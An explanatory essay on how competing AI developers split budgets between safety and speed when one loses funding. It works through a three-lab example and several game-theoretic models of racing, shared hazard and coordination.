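# Safety spending by competing AI developers when one of them cuts back in a downturn

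## The question and the terms it needs

AI developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. They fund safety work from the same budgets they use to compete with one another. Safety spending is the money, staff and compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) that a developer uses to make AI systems less likely to cause harm. Speed spending is what it uses to make models more capable sooner. Some of the benefit of safety spending goes to people who did not pay for it, including rival developers. In a downturn, investors give developers less money or offer it on worse terms. If one developer then cuts its safety spending, the cut can also affect its rivals and others who benefit from that spending.

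In an illustrative example that describes no real company, three labs, A, B and C, each have a budget of 40 and spend 10 on safety and 30 on speed. A's budget then falls to 32, while B's and C's stay at 40. The example leaves out the cost of serving customers, which real developers pay from the same pool. For comparison, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) sets the compute of a lab at full speed at 5 percent for safety, 50 percent for capabilities research and the rest for customer services, and labels the 5 percent an assumption.

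A downturn could reduce only A's budget because some developers depend more on outside funding than others. AI shares have been sliding since October 2026, partly, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026), because investors worry about how much debt is funding data centre construction. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* points out that large technology firms had plenty of cash when the boom began, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic need lenders and investors to keep funding them. The same article raises the possibility that cash-rich companies could buy compute very cheaply after a crash. In that case B and C would still have 40, and it would buy more compute than before.

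### Three ways to cut 8

A can cut its budget by the missing 8 in many ways. Three are enough to show the range, assuming for now that B and C change nothing.

| A's choice | A's safety spending | A's speed spending | A's safety share | A's shortfall in speed spending against each rival | Safety spending of all three labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 10 | 30 | 25% | 0 | 30 |
| Proportional cut | 8 | 24 | 25% | 6 | 28 |
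| Safety protected | 10 | 22 | 31% | 8 | 30 |
| Safety cut first | 4 | 28 | 12.5% | 2 | 24 |

A cuts total spending in all three cases, but this alone does not show what happens to its safety spending. Safety spending is unchanged in one case and falls by more than half in another, where safety takes 6 of the 8 units cut despite being only a quarter of the old budget. The safety share (safety spending divided by the total budget) does not show the change in safety spending either. Under the proportional cut, the share stays at 25 percent while safety spending falls by a fifth. Under the protected budget, the share rises to 31 percent, although A buys no more safety than before.

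An outsider usually cannot fill in such a table for a real developer. Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows a compute bill of about $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of it went into training, research and internal use. That breakdown has no separate line for safety. The company manages its compute as one shared resource and does not disclose how it decides the split. If the bill fell by a fifth next year, a reader of the accounts would not know which row of the table applied.

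Changes in the organisation chart are a poor substitute for the missing figures. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it. Nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk, and apparently no one lost a job. A month earlier, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president.

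Neither change necessarily reduced safety spending. Lab A could spread its safety staff across its research teams and still spend 10 on safety, or keep a safety team under its old name and spend 4. A reorganisation can still make the same spending less effective. Constantin observes that no single team now has the whole picture of OpenAI's catastrophic risks, which might have that effect. Outsiders also find it harder to count safety staff once safety and capability researchers share a department.

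A lab can also shift spending towards safety without changing its total. In late November 2026 Anthropic said that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to work on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that it had already moved dozens, mostly from the teams that train models and run them for customers. In the example, a lab would keep its budget of 40 and raise its safety spending from 10 to, say, 13. The evidence for the shift is an essay by the company's own chief executive, and a count of transferred employees does not show how much spending changed. But we do know where the people came from, which a figure for total spending would not show.

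### What safety spending buys, and for whom

Safety spending can fund quite different things, and the effect on B and C depends on what A cuts.

*Research* is the work of finding out how to make models safe, including how to train them to do what people intend and how to see what goes on inside them. The developer gains from its own findings, and so does everyone else if it publishes them. Amodei (2026) relies on this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay in which he announced the staff moves as Anthropic's chief executive, since other companies can adopt a safety method once it is public. In Gan's model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that lowers the danger at every later level of capability, so a cut today also leaves stronger models less safe in later years. Customers gain indirectly through better models, and the public gains if the research prevents a disaster.

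*Testing before release* means looking for faults and dangerous capabilities before outsiders can use a model. Who benefits depends on the fault. Catching an ordinary fault gives customers a more reliable product and saves the developer complaints, lost sales and perhaps a lawsuit. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore argues that fierce competition will lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. It does not extend this argument to catastrophes, which are so rare and uncertain that work to prevent them gives a developer no clear or reliable advantage over its rivals. As evidence, it cites a growing number of stories about leading firms that rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories fit the argument but don't prove it, since a firm may also rush a test because it thinks the danger is small. Tests for dangerous capabilities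 mainly benefit the public, but they also benefit rivals to the extent that a catastrophe would have hurt them.

*Safeguards and monitoring* apply to a model in use. They include filters that block dangerous requests and systems that track what the model does. According to Amodei, whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards around it and on how its developer tests them. Most of the people these safeguards protect are not customers. Customers benefit when monitoring catches a model about to damage their systems, and the developer benefits by avoiding a scandal. A's filters don't make B's model safer, so B benefits only because A's model is less likely to cause a disaster that would also hurt B.

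*Security* keeps thieves away from a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The developer's own interest is clearest here because the weights and the methods behind them are what it has to sell. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the new systems as protection against weight theft. The public benefits because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. Customers benefit if the same defences cover their data. Rivals gain little directly, and any that hoped to steal the weights are worse off.

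A lab that is short of money would therefore probably cut published research and tests for rare catastrophes before security and ordinary product testing. If so, work that serves A makes up a larger share of the 4 units left after a deep cut than of the original 10, and the 6 units cut are those that mostly benefited others. This is a conjecture based on who benefits from each kind of work, and a developer that cares about the public for its own sake might choose differently.

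### How each lab's choice depends on the others

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, supplies the vocabulary for the rest of the problem.

A **best response** is the choice that serves a developer best, given what its rivals do. If B and C each keep spending 10 on safety and 30 on speed, A's best response is whichever split of its budget of 32 leaves A best off. It could be any of the three splits in the table.

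An **equilibrium** is a set of choices in which each developer's choice is a best response to the others'. Three labs that each spend 10 on safety are in equilibrium if none of them would gain by changing its spending alone. The labs need not have agreed to an equilibrium, and they may all prefer a different outcome. In Gan's model, three competing labs each put half of their compute into capability research, although all three would be better off if they all put in far less. There can also be more than one equilibrium. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that choose how fast to develop while safety advances at its own rate. When the risk of disaster is low, racing at full speed is an equilibrium and the paper's strategy of mutual restraint is not. When the risk is high, the reverse is true, and at intermediate risk both are equilibria. A shock to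 A might therefore change everyone's spending a little, or conceivably move the labs from one equilibrium to another.

Safety spending is a **strategic complement** when a cut by one developer makes its rivals want to cut too. For example, if A cuts its spending from 10 to 8, B responds by cutting from 10 to 9. Safety spending is a **strategic substitute** when a cut by one developer makes its rivals want to spend more, so B would respond to the same cut by raising its spending to 11. The terms come from the economics of firms that decide how much to produce, and the definitions alone don't determine which case holds for AI. Related models also leave the direction of the response uncertain. In Gan's, when one lab holds back on capability research, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize relative to what each lab would keep anyway.

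A **shared hazard** is the risk of a catastrophe that any one developer could cause and all would suffer. If A cuts safety to 4 and its model then causes a disaster, B and C lose their businesses too, although they cut nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Hazard in these models is a rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time and across labs, and if the total is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11 percent. Suppose A, B and C each contribute 0.04 of that total, and A's cut doubles its contribution to 0.08. The total rises to 0.16, and the probability rises to about 15 percent for all three labs.

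### Two channels from A to its rivals

A's cut reaches B and C by two routes, and they can pull in different directions.

One is the race for the prize, the extra profit or position that goes to the leading developer. A's chance of winning depends on its speed relative to B's and C's. In Gan's version of the contest, only the differences between arrival dates matter, so nobody's odds would change if every lab finished a month earlier. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third when all three are level. When A protects its safety budget, it falls 8 behind each rival in speed spending, and B and C may relax or may see a chance to pull further ahead. When A cuts safety first, it falls only 2 behind, and B and C face nearly the same competitor as before.

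Competition can reward safety as well as speed. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company known for responsible practice attracts recruits and customers, and its competitors copy the practice to keep up. He runs a company that markets itself partly on safety, and he also calls the opposite, a race to the bottom, very real. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, makes the more general point that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change how competition affects safety.

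The other route is the protection that the labs share. When A cuts safety spending, B loses findings that A would have published and becomes more exposed to a disaster caused by A. The last column of the table, total safety spending, is a crude measure of this shared protection. The total stays at 30 if A protects its safety budget and drops to 28 or 24 if it does not. The measure is crude because two labs may pay for the same discovery, and because money that B spends on filters does not put filters on A's model.

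If A protects its safety spending when it cuts back, nearly all of the effect therefore comes through the race, whereas if it cuts safety first, most of the effect comes through the shared protection. The two routes are not fully separate, since slower development at A may itself reduce the danger to everyone.

Gan tries to measure the two forces by removing them one at a time. With both present, each of three labs puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research. If the prize is instead awarded by lottery, regardless of who is ahead, that share falls to 0.33 percent. If the contest stays but each lab counts all of the hazard its own research adds, instead of a third, the share falls to 3.1 percent. The forces multiply each other because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed three times the weight.

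These results are for an invented scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would arrive at 50 percent. The model also fixes each lab's safety share at 5 percent, so it describes how fast labs go but not how A would divide its 32. Answering that requires a model in which developers choose the division themselves. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) describes one such model, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as a race in which firms choose once how to split resources between speed and safety.

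The first question is how A spends its budget of 32, since its rivals would respond differently to safety spending of 10, 8 or 4. The second is what B and C do. If A drops to 4 and each of them cuts safety spending by 1, the three labs together spend 22. If each adds 3, the total returns to 30, but B and C pay for 26 of it, up from 20. The third question is how much safety that total buys, which depends on what the money was spent on and who can use the results. The last is which rules could lead to a better outcome, a safety floor (a minimum that every developer must meet) or a joint commitment by the labs, and whether a lab that has just lost a fifth of its budget would keep to them.

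## How competition sets what a developer spends on safety

The more lab A spends on safety, the less it has to spend on speed. How much speed it will give up depends on how close B and C are, what the leader wins, and how much of the danger depends on A's own choice. In most models, competing developers take fewer precautions than they would if they chose together. The models differ on how large this gap is and whether more rivals widen it. But in one model of ordinary product faults, competition increases safety spending.

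### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers chose.

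A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ sets how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. When μ is small, the teams are nearly level, so dropping a few precautions can decide the race.

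Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Both have chosen the same *s*, and one considers lowering it by a tiny amount ε.

1. Its chance of winning, which was one half, rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se*. The expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
3. In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less likely to be safe. That costs it ε/2.
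4. Neither team wants to change when gain and cost are equal, so *se*/μ = 1/2, which gives *s* = μ/(2*e*).

If μ is at least 2*e*, both teams choose total safety. Otherwise, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(2*e*). With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. If both had chosen total safety, each would still have won half the time, with no disaster. Neither team gained an advantage by cutting safety, and each team's expected payoff fell from 0.5 to 0.25.

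The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has more reason to take risks, and a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1.

When all teams have full information, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader's level of precautions is *s*, the second team would have to lower its own to *s* − Δ to catch up, and its success would then be worth *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The two values are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the most caution the leader can take without giving the second team a reason to cut its precautions and catch up. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses *s* = 0.2 and runs an 80 percent risk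 of disaster.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Disaster is least likely in every row when the teams know nothing about their capabilities. Which of the other two cases is worse depends on enmity. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers knew almost nothing about their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Developers now publish test results for each new model, so they probably know much more about where they stand.

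Halving enmity eliminates the danger when the teams know nothing, and reduces it in the other two cases. The paper suggests lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects.

Teams in the model have no budgets, and precautions only slow them down, so we can't use the formula to work out how A would divide its 32. The formula does show which factors would affect A's decision to protect safety, including how close the next lab is.

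### The price of one more month

Gan puts the same trade-off in terms of time. Delay gives safety research longer to reduce the danger, but it costs a lab money and possibly the lead. The hurdle is the reduction in hazard that a lab must see before it accepts one more month of delay. For a racing lab the hurdle is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

and for a common rule, which sets one pace for every lab, it is just *r*. The symbols mean the following:

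- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, the proportion of its value that a payoff loses by arriving a month later.
- κ is the contest sensitivity, or how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. At κ = 0.075, each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08.
- π is the prize share, the part of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. The labs keep the rest whoever leads.

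With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, *Nr* is 0.75 percent and κ(*N* − 1)π is 7.5 percent. Their sum is about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the 0.25 percent that a common rule requires.

To illustrate the formula, suppose three evenly matched labs each have a one-in-three chance of winning a prize worth three times what each keeps whether or not it wins. If only lab A arrives a month later, its chance of winning falls by about 1.7 percentage points, which lowers its expected payoff by 2.5 percent. Discounting lowers it by another 0.25 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent.

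A's delay doesn't reduce the danger from B and C, so it lowers the industry's hazard by only a third as much as a month's delay by all three would. A therefore breaks even only if a month's delay by all three is worth three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, all three wait, so none falls behind and the only loss is the 0.25 percent.

Each month of delay reduces the risk of catastrophe a lot when labs are moving fast, and less as they slow down. Racing labs therefore stop slowing down much sooner than they would under a common rule. The takeoff period runs from the first model that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through it in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule it lasts 69 months, and the probability is 6 percent. If the rule may delay the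 end of this period by no more than 12 months, the period lasts 30 months and the probability is 47 percent.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Because Gan also fitted κ to the assumed pace, the model cannot be evidence that labs race this fast. The model is useful for comparing racing with a common rule, but the result depends heavily on the assumed danger. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the common rule's. Below about 12 percent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed pace, because discounting and the neglected hazard alone would make labs go faster than that.

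The model fixes the safety share at 5 percent of compute because serving customers adds nothing to a lab's payoff in this game, so a lab free to choose would move all its customer compute into safety. No real developer could do that and stay in business. This limits what the model can show about budgets. The hurdle still affects the split between speed and safety, since a lab that moves resources from speed to safety also arrives later.

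A downturn could change the hurdle in two ways. If investors demand higher returns, *r* rises, but doubling it to 0.5 percent would add only 0.75 points to the racing hurdle. If investors pull back because they expect less profit from leading, π may fall, and halving it would lower the hurdle by 3.75 points. In Gan's calculations, labs that face the smaller prize share put 8 percent of their compute into capability research instead of 50, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. On these numbers, the profit investors expect from leading matters much more than the returns they demand.

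If every lab published all its capability findings immediately, there would be no contest, because each lab's research would advance the whole industry's frontier and none could get ahead. The hurdle would then fall to *r*. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what is published.

### Why cautious developers match reckless ones

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives a reason why labs that give more weight to catastrophe might not keep tighter restrictions than other labs.

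Each player in this model decides how loosely to restrict its technology, for example how much an AI may do without human approval. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and improve the player's chance of winning a prize, but restrictions looser than some unknown threshold cause a catastrophe for everyone. Whether that happens depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions.

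Suppose B has set its looseness at 7 and A is at 5. A will move up to 7, because this makes it more competitive and adds no danger beyond what B already creates. Any player below the loosest has the same reason to move up, so in equilibrium (leaving aside strategies that involve chance) all of them choose the same level. This is true even if A fears catastrophe far more than B does.

A player that goes beyond 7 raises the risk for everyone, including itself. The player that values winning most is the most tempted to do this, so whether the group can stay at 7 depends only on that player. There can be several levels at which the group can stay, and removing all restrictions is always one of them.

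The risk of catastrophe can be large even when the players care little about winning. Polborn works through a case in which the probability of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness, and each player values a catastrophe at −1, surviving without the prize at 0 and winning at 0.1. If a small advantage in strength improves the odds of winning only moderately (a contest exponent of 3), two players run a 7 percent risk of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium. If it improves them much more (an exponent of 30), the risk is 42 percent, provided that removing all restrictions would be even more dangerous.

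The conclusion that all developers end up equally lax about safety depends on the assumption that only the laxest developer creates danger. If A's and B's systems could each cause a catastrophe independently, as in Gan's model, A's restraint would still reduce the risk, and A would have some reason to stay stricter. The argument fits best where one failure by any developer is enough to cause a catastrophe and further failures add little harm.

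The basic model also assumes that loosening safety costs nothing. This fits some decisions, such as skipping a round of tests, which a lab can do even when it is short of money. It doesn't fit buying more compute. Polborn notes that when more power costs money, players who value winning much less than the others may choose to stay behind.

### Whether more rivals make it worse

The three models differ on how the number of competitors affects the probability of catastrophe, which the table shows for one version of each model. In the version of the 2013 race used here, the teams know nothing about capabilities, and μ and *e* both equal 1. In the version of Polborn, winning is worth 0.1 and the contest is highly decisive. The percentages describe different invented situations, so only the direction of change within each column is meaningful.

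| Developers | Armstrong and colleagues | Gan | Polborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 42% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 39% |
| 4 | 75% | 81% | 35% |

In Gan's model, the racing hurdle is 5.0 percent a month with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. The share of compute that goes to capability research rises from 11 percent to 50 percent and then to the maximum of 95 percent. Each extra lab adds a rival whose prize the others can take. With more labs, each one also accounts for a smaller part of the total hazard, so its restraint achieves less.

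That second effect depends on an assumption about how hazard adds up across labs. Gan's main version assumes that total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead adds its own fixed amount, a lab's restraint removes the same amount of hazard however many rivals it has. The contest part of the hurdle then peaks at three labs and declines, so labs may race less hard as their number grows beyond three. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, up to five labs, because each additional lab adds hazard.

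Polborn gets the opposite result because a player's own destruction is equally bad for it however many others die too, while a slight advantage is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Safety is therefore worst with two competitors, as long as winning is worth no more to a player than survival. A sole developer would be safer than competing ones, since it has nobody to beat.

Even in the 2013 model, adding teams can reduce the probability of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. With enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from 3 percent to about 1 percent when μ = 5, but raises it from 56 to 72 percent when μ = 1.

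This disagreement matters in a downturn because a lab that loses its funding may close or merge. If A disappeared, B and C would slow down a good deal in Gan's calibration but become slightly more reckless in Polborn's example. Neither calculation allows for B and C buying A's chips. Gan keeps each lab's compute the same when the number of labs changes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and adding firms still increases speed in their model.

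I would give more weight to the direction of the effect in Gan's model when several labs could each cause a catastrophe, and to the direction in Polborn's when nearly all the danger comes from the most reckless lab.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if neither defects than if both do. People often describe the AI race this way. If they are right, A gains by cutting safety whatever it expects B and C to do, and a promise not to cut is worth little unless someone enforces it.

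*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the research organisation RAND, works out when such a race is a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, two countries can each develop AI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most economic and military tasks. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of getting there first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c* when one of them reaches artificial general intelligence.

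Some invented numbers show how this works. Let coming first be worth 10 and coming second 2, and let *x* be 0.25.

| Shared cost (*c*) | Both hold back | Only one accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 each | 7 for the one that accelerates, 3 for the other | 5 each |
| 3 | 6 each | 5 for the one that accelerates, 1 for the other | 3 each |

When the cost, *c*, is 1, a country does better by accelerating whatever the other does (7 against 6, and 5 against 3), so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 3, a country does better to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back (6 against 5), but to accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate (3 against 1). This is a coordination game with two equilibria. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below (0.5 − *x*) times the difference in payoff between coming first and second, a threshold of 2 here.

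The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that the danger may already be too high for the race to be the prisoner's dilemma many people assume it is. In its model, each side either builds superintelligence or pauses. If both pause, nothing changes and both get 0. A side that builds alone gains *W* if it keeps control of its AI, but with probability *q* it loses control and everyone loses *D*. Building alone is better than pausing only if (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, which means *q* must be below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If *q* is above that point, a side that trusts the other to pause will pause too.

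If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the dividing line is a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. The calculation leaves out how bad losing the race would be, because a side cannot lose to a rival that has paused. Fear of losing matters only when a side doubts that the other will keep its word.

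One reader replied that a leader who hopes powerful AI will stop ageing, for instance, might want to win as much as they want to avoid a catastrophe. The dividing line would then be a 50 percent risk of catastrophe, and few developers put the risk that high. The mathematics in the essay is therefore consistent with that in the RAND report. Neither settles how likely a catastrophe is, how bad the decision-makers think it would be or how much they want to win.

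Labs also have more options than building or pausing, since A can cut safety spending by 8, by 2, or not at all. In Gan's model the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that had agreed to the common pace would gain by speeding up again. Polborn's model can have several equilibria, as a coordination game does. The effect of a cut by A depends on which description is right. In a prisoner's dilemma, B and C were already spending as little as suited them, whereas in a coordination game, A's cut could destroy the trust that kept them spending more.

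### Where competition rewards safety

In all of these models, precautions make a developer less competitive by assumption. But precautions against ordinary faults could plausibly make it more competitive, because lost sales, lawsuits and scandal give a developer its own reasons to prevent such faults.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes how competition could set a developer's safety spending when one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, which use it in their own products. For example, competing travel agencies might use the model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

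The provider first decides how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. Training on more safety data reduces accidents, but each extra batch of data helps less than the last.

Competing firms generally invest more in safety here than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot has fewer costly accidents, so its owner can offer customers more and take business from rivals. The owner gains that business, but much of it is only a transfer within the industry. The labs Gan describes also try to take business from one another, but by getting to market sooner. Competition can therefore push spending towards speed or safety, depending on which wins customers.

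The size of the effect depends on how many firms there are and how similar their products are. With three firms, products halfway between unrelated and identical, and accident costs that halve when the amount of safety data doubles, Tsoy's formulas imply that the firms choose a level of safety about 29 percent above the one that would maximise industry profit. That level is still about 9 percent below the one that would be best for firms and customers together, and this measure of what is best does not directly include the harm that accidents do to customers.

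The provider's safety work improves every firm's product, but the provider receives only part of the benefit through its fees, so it may invest too little. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately, so no one arranges that payment. The provider earns more from safety work as it serves more firms, and with enough of them it may do so much that the firms add none of their own.

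Labs A, B and C are closer to the provider than to the travel agencies, since they sell models that others build on. Tsoy's main model has only one provider, so its result that competition raises safety investment is about the firms that buy the provider's AI model. The result would apply to the labs only to the extent that business customers can tell which lab's model is safer and choose accordingly.

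The analysis also excludes catastrophic risk and covers only lower-impact errors, such as toxic output or bad advice, which makes it easier to reconcile with the racing models. A travel agency can count complaints about its chatbot and switch to a better one, but catastrophes are too rare for customers to compare labs that way. Competition could therefore lead a lab to spend generously on reliability and very little on reducing catastrophic risk, and its total safety spending would not show the difference.

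In Tsoy's model, stronger competition can reduce total investment even in safety that is rewarded, because it lowers firms' profits and therefore the return on making a product safer. A smaller market has a similar effect. Firms in the model can always pay for an investment that is worth making, but a lab that has just lost a fifth of its budget may be unable to, and might cut safety work that would have earned back its cost.

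## How a fall in funding is divided between speed and safety

When lab A's budget falls from 40 to 32, keeping the old proportions would take 2 from safety and 6 from speed, but A has no particular reason to keep them. A fall in funding can change how much A gains from speed, how much a given amount of safety costs, and how long A can afford to wait for returns on either. Theory does not predict a single direction for all of these effects, and they can differ depending on whether only A loses funding or every lab does.

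### When every lab has less

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Safety lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe but delays AGI. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe, given that AGI arrives, depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size.

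Below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though they expect a loss. Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would harm a firm even if it had stayed out of the race, so it may as well try to win.

According to the same article, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because each firm can then afford both speed and safety. Since the effect changes sign at the critical size, extra resources should make AGI more dangerous when there are many. A loss of resources reverses both effects:

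| Market size | Arrival of AGI | Risk of doom if AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Below the critical size | Later | Higher |
| Above the critical size | Later | Lower |

The risk over the next few years can fall even when the risk on arrival rises. Suppose a downturn raises the risk on arrival from 20 to 22 percent, but lowers the chance that AGI arrives within ten years from 60 to 50 percent. The chance of doom within ten years then falls from 12 to 11 percent.

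The paper's result concerns the resources of each firm, so it fits a downturn in which all firms lose funding. A much simpler hypothetical race shows why the effect may be different when only A loses funding.

Each lab chooses *a*, the share of its budget that goes to speed. Spending more on speed makes it more likely to finish in any given year. If it finishes first, it causes a catastrophe with probability *a*. A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to every lab. Labs discount later payoffs by 2 percent a year. A lab that put its whole budget of 40 into speed would finish at a rate of 10 percent a year.

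1. Finishing first is worth 1 − 2*a* on average, so a little more speed gives A an extra chance of that payoff.
2. More speed also makes A's own system more dangerous if it finishes first, which costs 2*a*. The net gain is 1 − 4*a*.
3. Finishing ends the race, so A gives up *U*, the payoff it expects while the race is still on.
4. A stops adding speed when 1 − 4*a* = *U*, which gives *a* = (1 − *U*)/4.

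A lab is more careful when its prospects, *U*, are better. If every budget falls, the race lasts longer and discounting moves *U* closer to zero. With two labs, *U* is positive, so *U* falls and the labs shift towards speed. With four, *U* is negative, so *U* rises and they shift towards safety. With three, *U* is zero and the balance between speed and safety doesn't change. If only lab A's budget falls, A is less likely to win, so its *U* falls however many labs there are.

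| Labs | A's speed share before | Every budget falls to 32 | Only A's budget falls to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.1% | 22.4% | 22.9% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 26.7% | 27.4% |

The last column holds the rivals' choices fixed. With four labs, a loss shared by all makes A slightly safer, while a loss to A alone makes it slightly more dangerous. The result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is therefore not a prediction about one lab in trouble. All the changes are smaller than one percentage point, but their size means little because it depends on the invented payoffs.

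The example also assumes that danger depends on the share of the budget that goes to speed. If it depends instead on the amount of safety work, A becomes less safe even when it keeps its old proportions, because the same share of a budget of 32 buys less safety work than it did when the budget was 40.

### When compute costs more

A downturn can also raise the price of compute. If lenders charge more to finance chips and data centres and the price rises by 25 percent, a budget of 40 buys only what 32 bought before.

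Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study how racing developers respond to such a change. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance is proportional to (speed compute)^β. The odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster are proportional to

(safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ).

The exponent α measures how fast safety improves with compute, and β measures how fast performance does. A third exponent, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller.

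A lab with less compute does less safety work, but its system is also weaker and so easier to make safe. Cutting the compute for both speed and safety by a fifth multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by 0.8^(α − θβ). When θβ is larger than α, the exponent is negative and the odds improve.

The same formula applies to A's three ways of cutting 8 if its budget is treated as compute. The dividing line is θ = 1 when α and β are both 0.5, as in one of the paper's examples. The last two columns show the change in A's odds of avoiding a disaster for one value of θ below 1 and one above. These are illustrative calculations, not equilibrium results from the paper.

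| A's choice | Safety | Speed | θ = 0.5 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional cut | 8 | 24 | −5% | +12% |
| Safety protected | 10 | 22 | +8% | +36% |
| Safety cut first | 4 | 28 | −36% | −32% |

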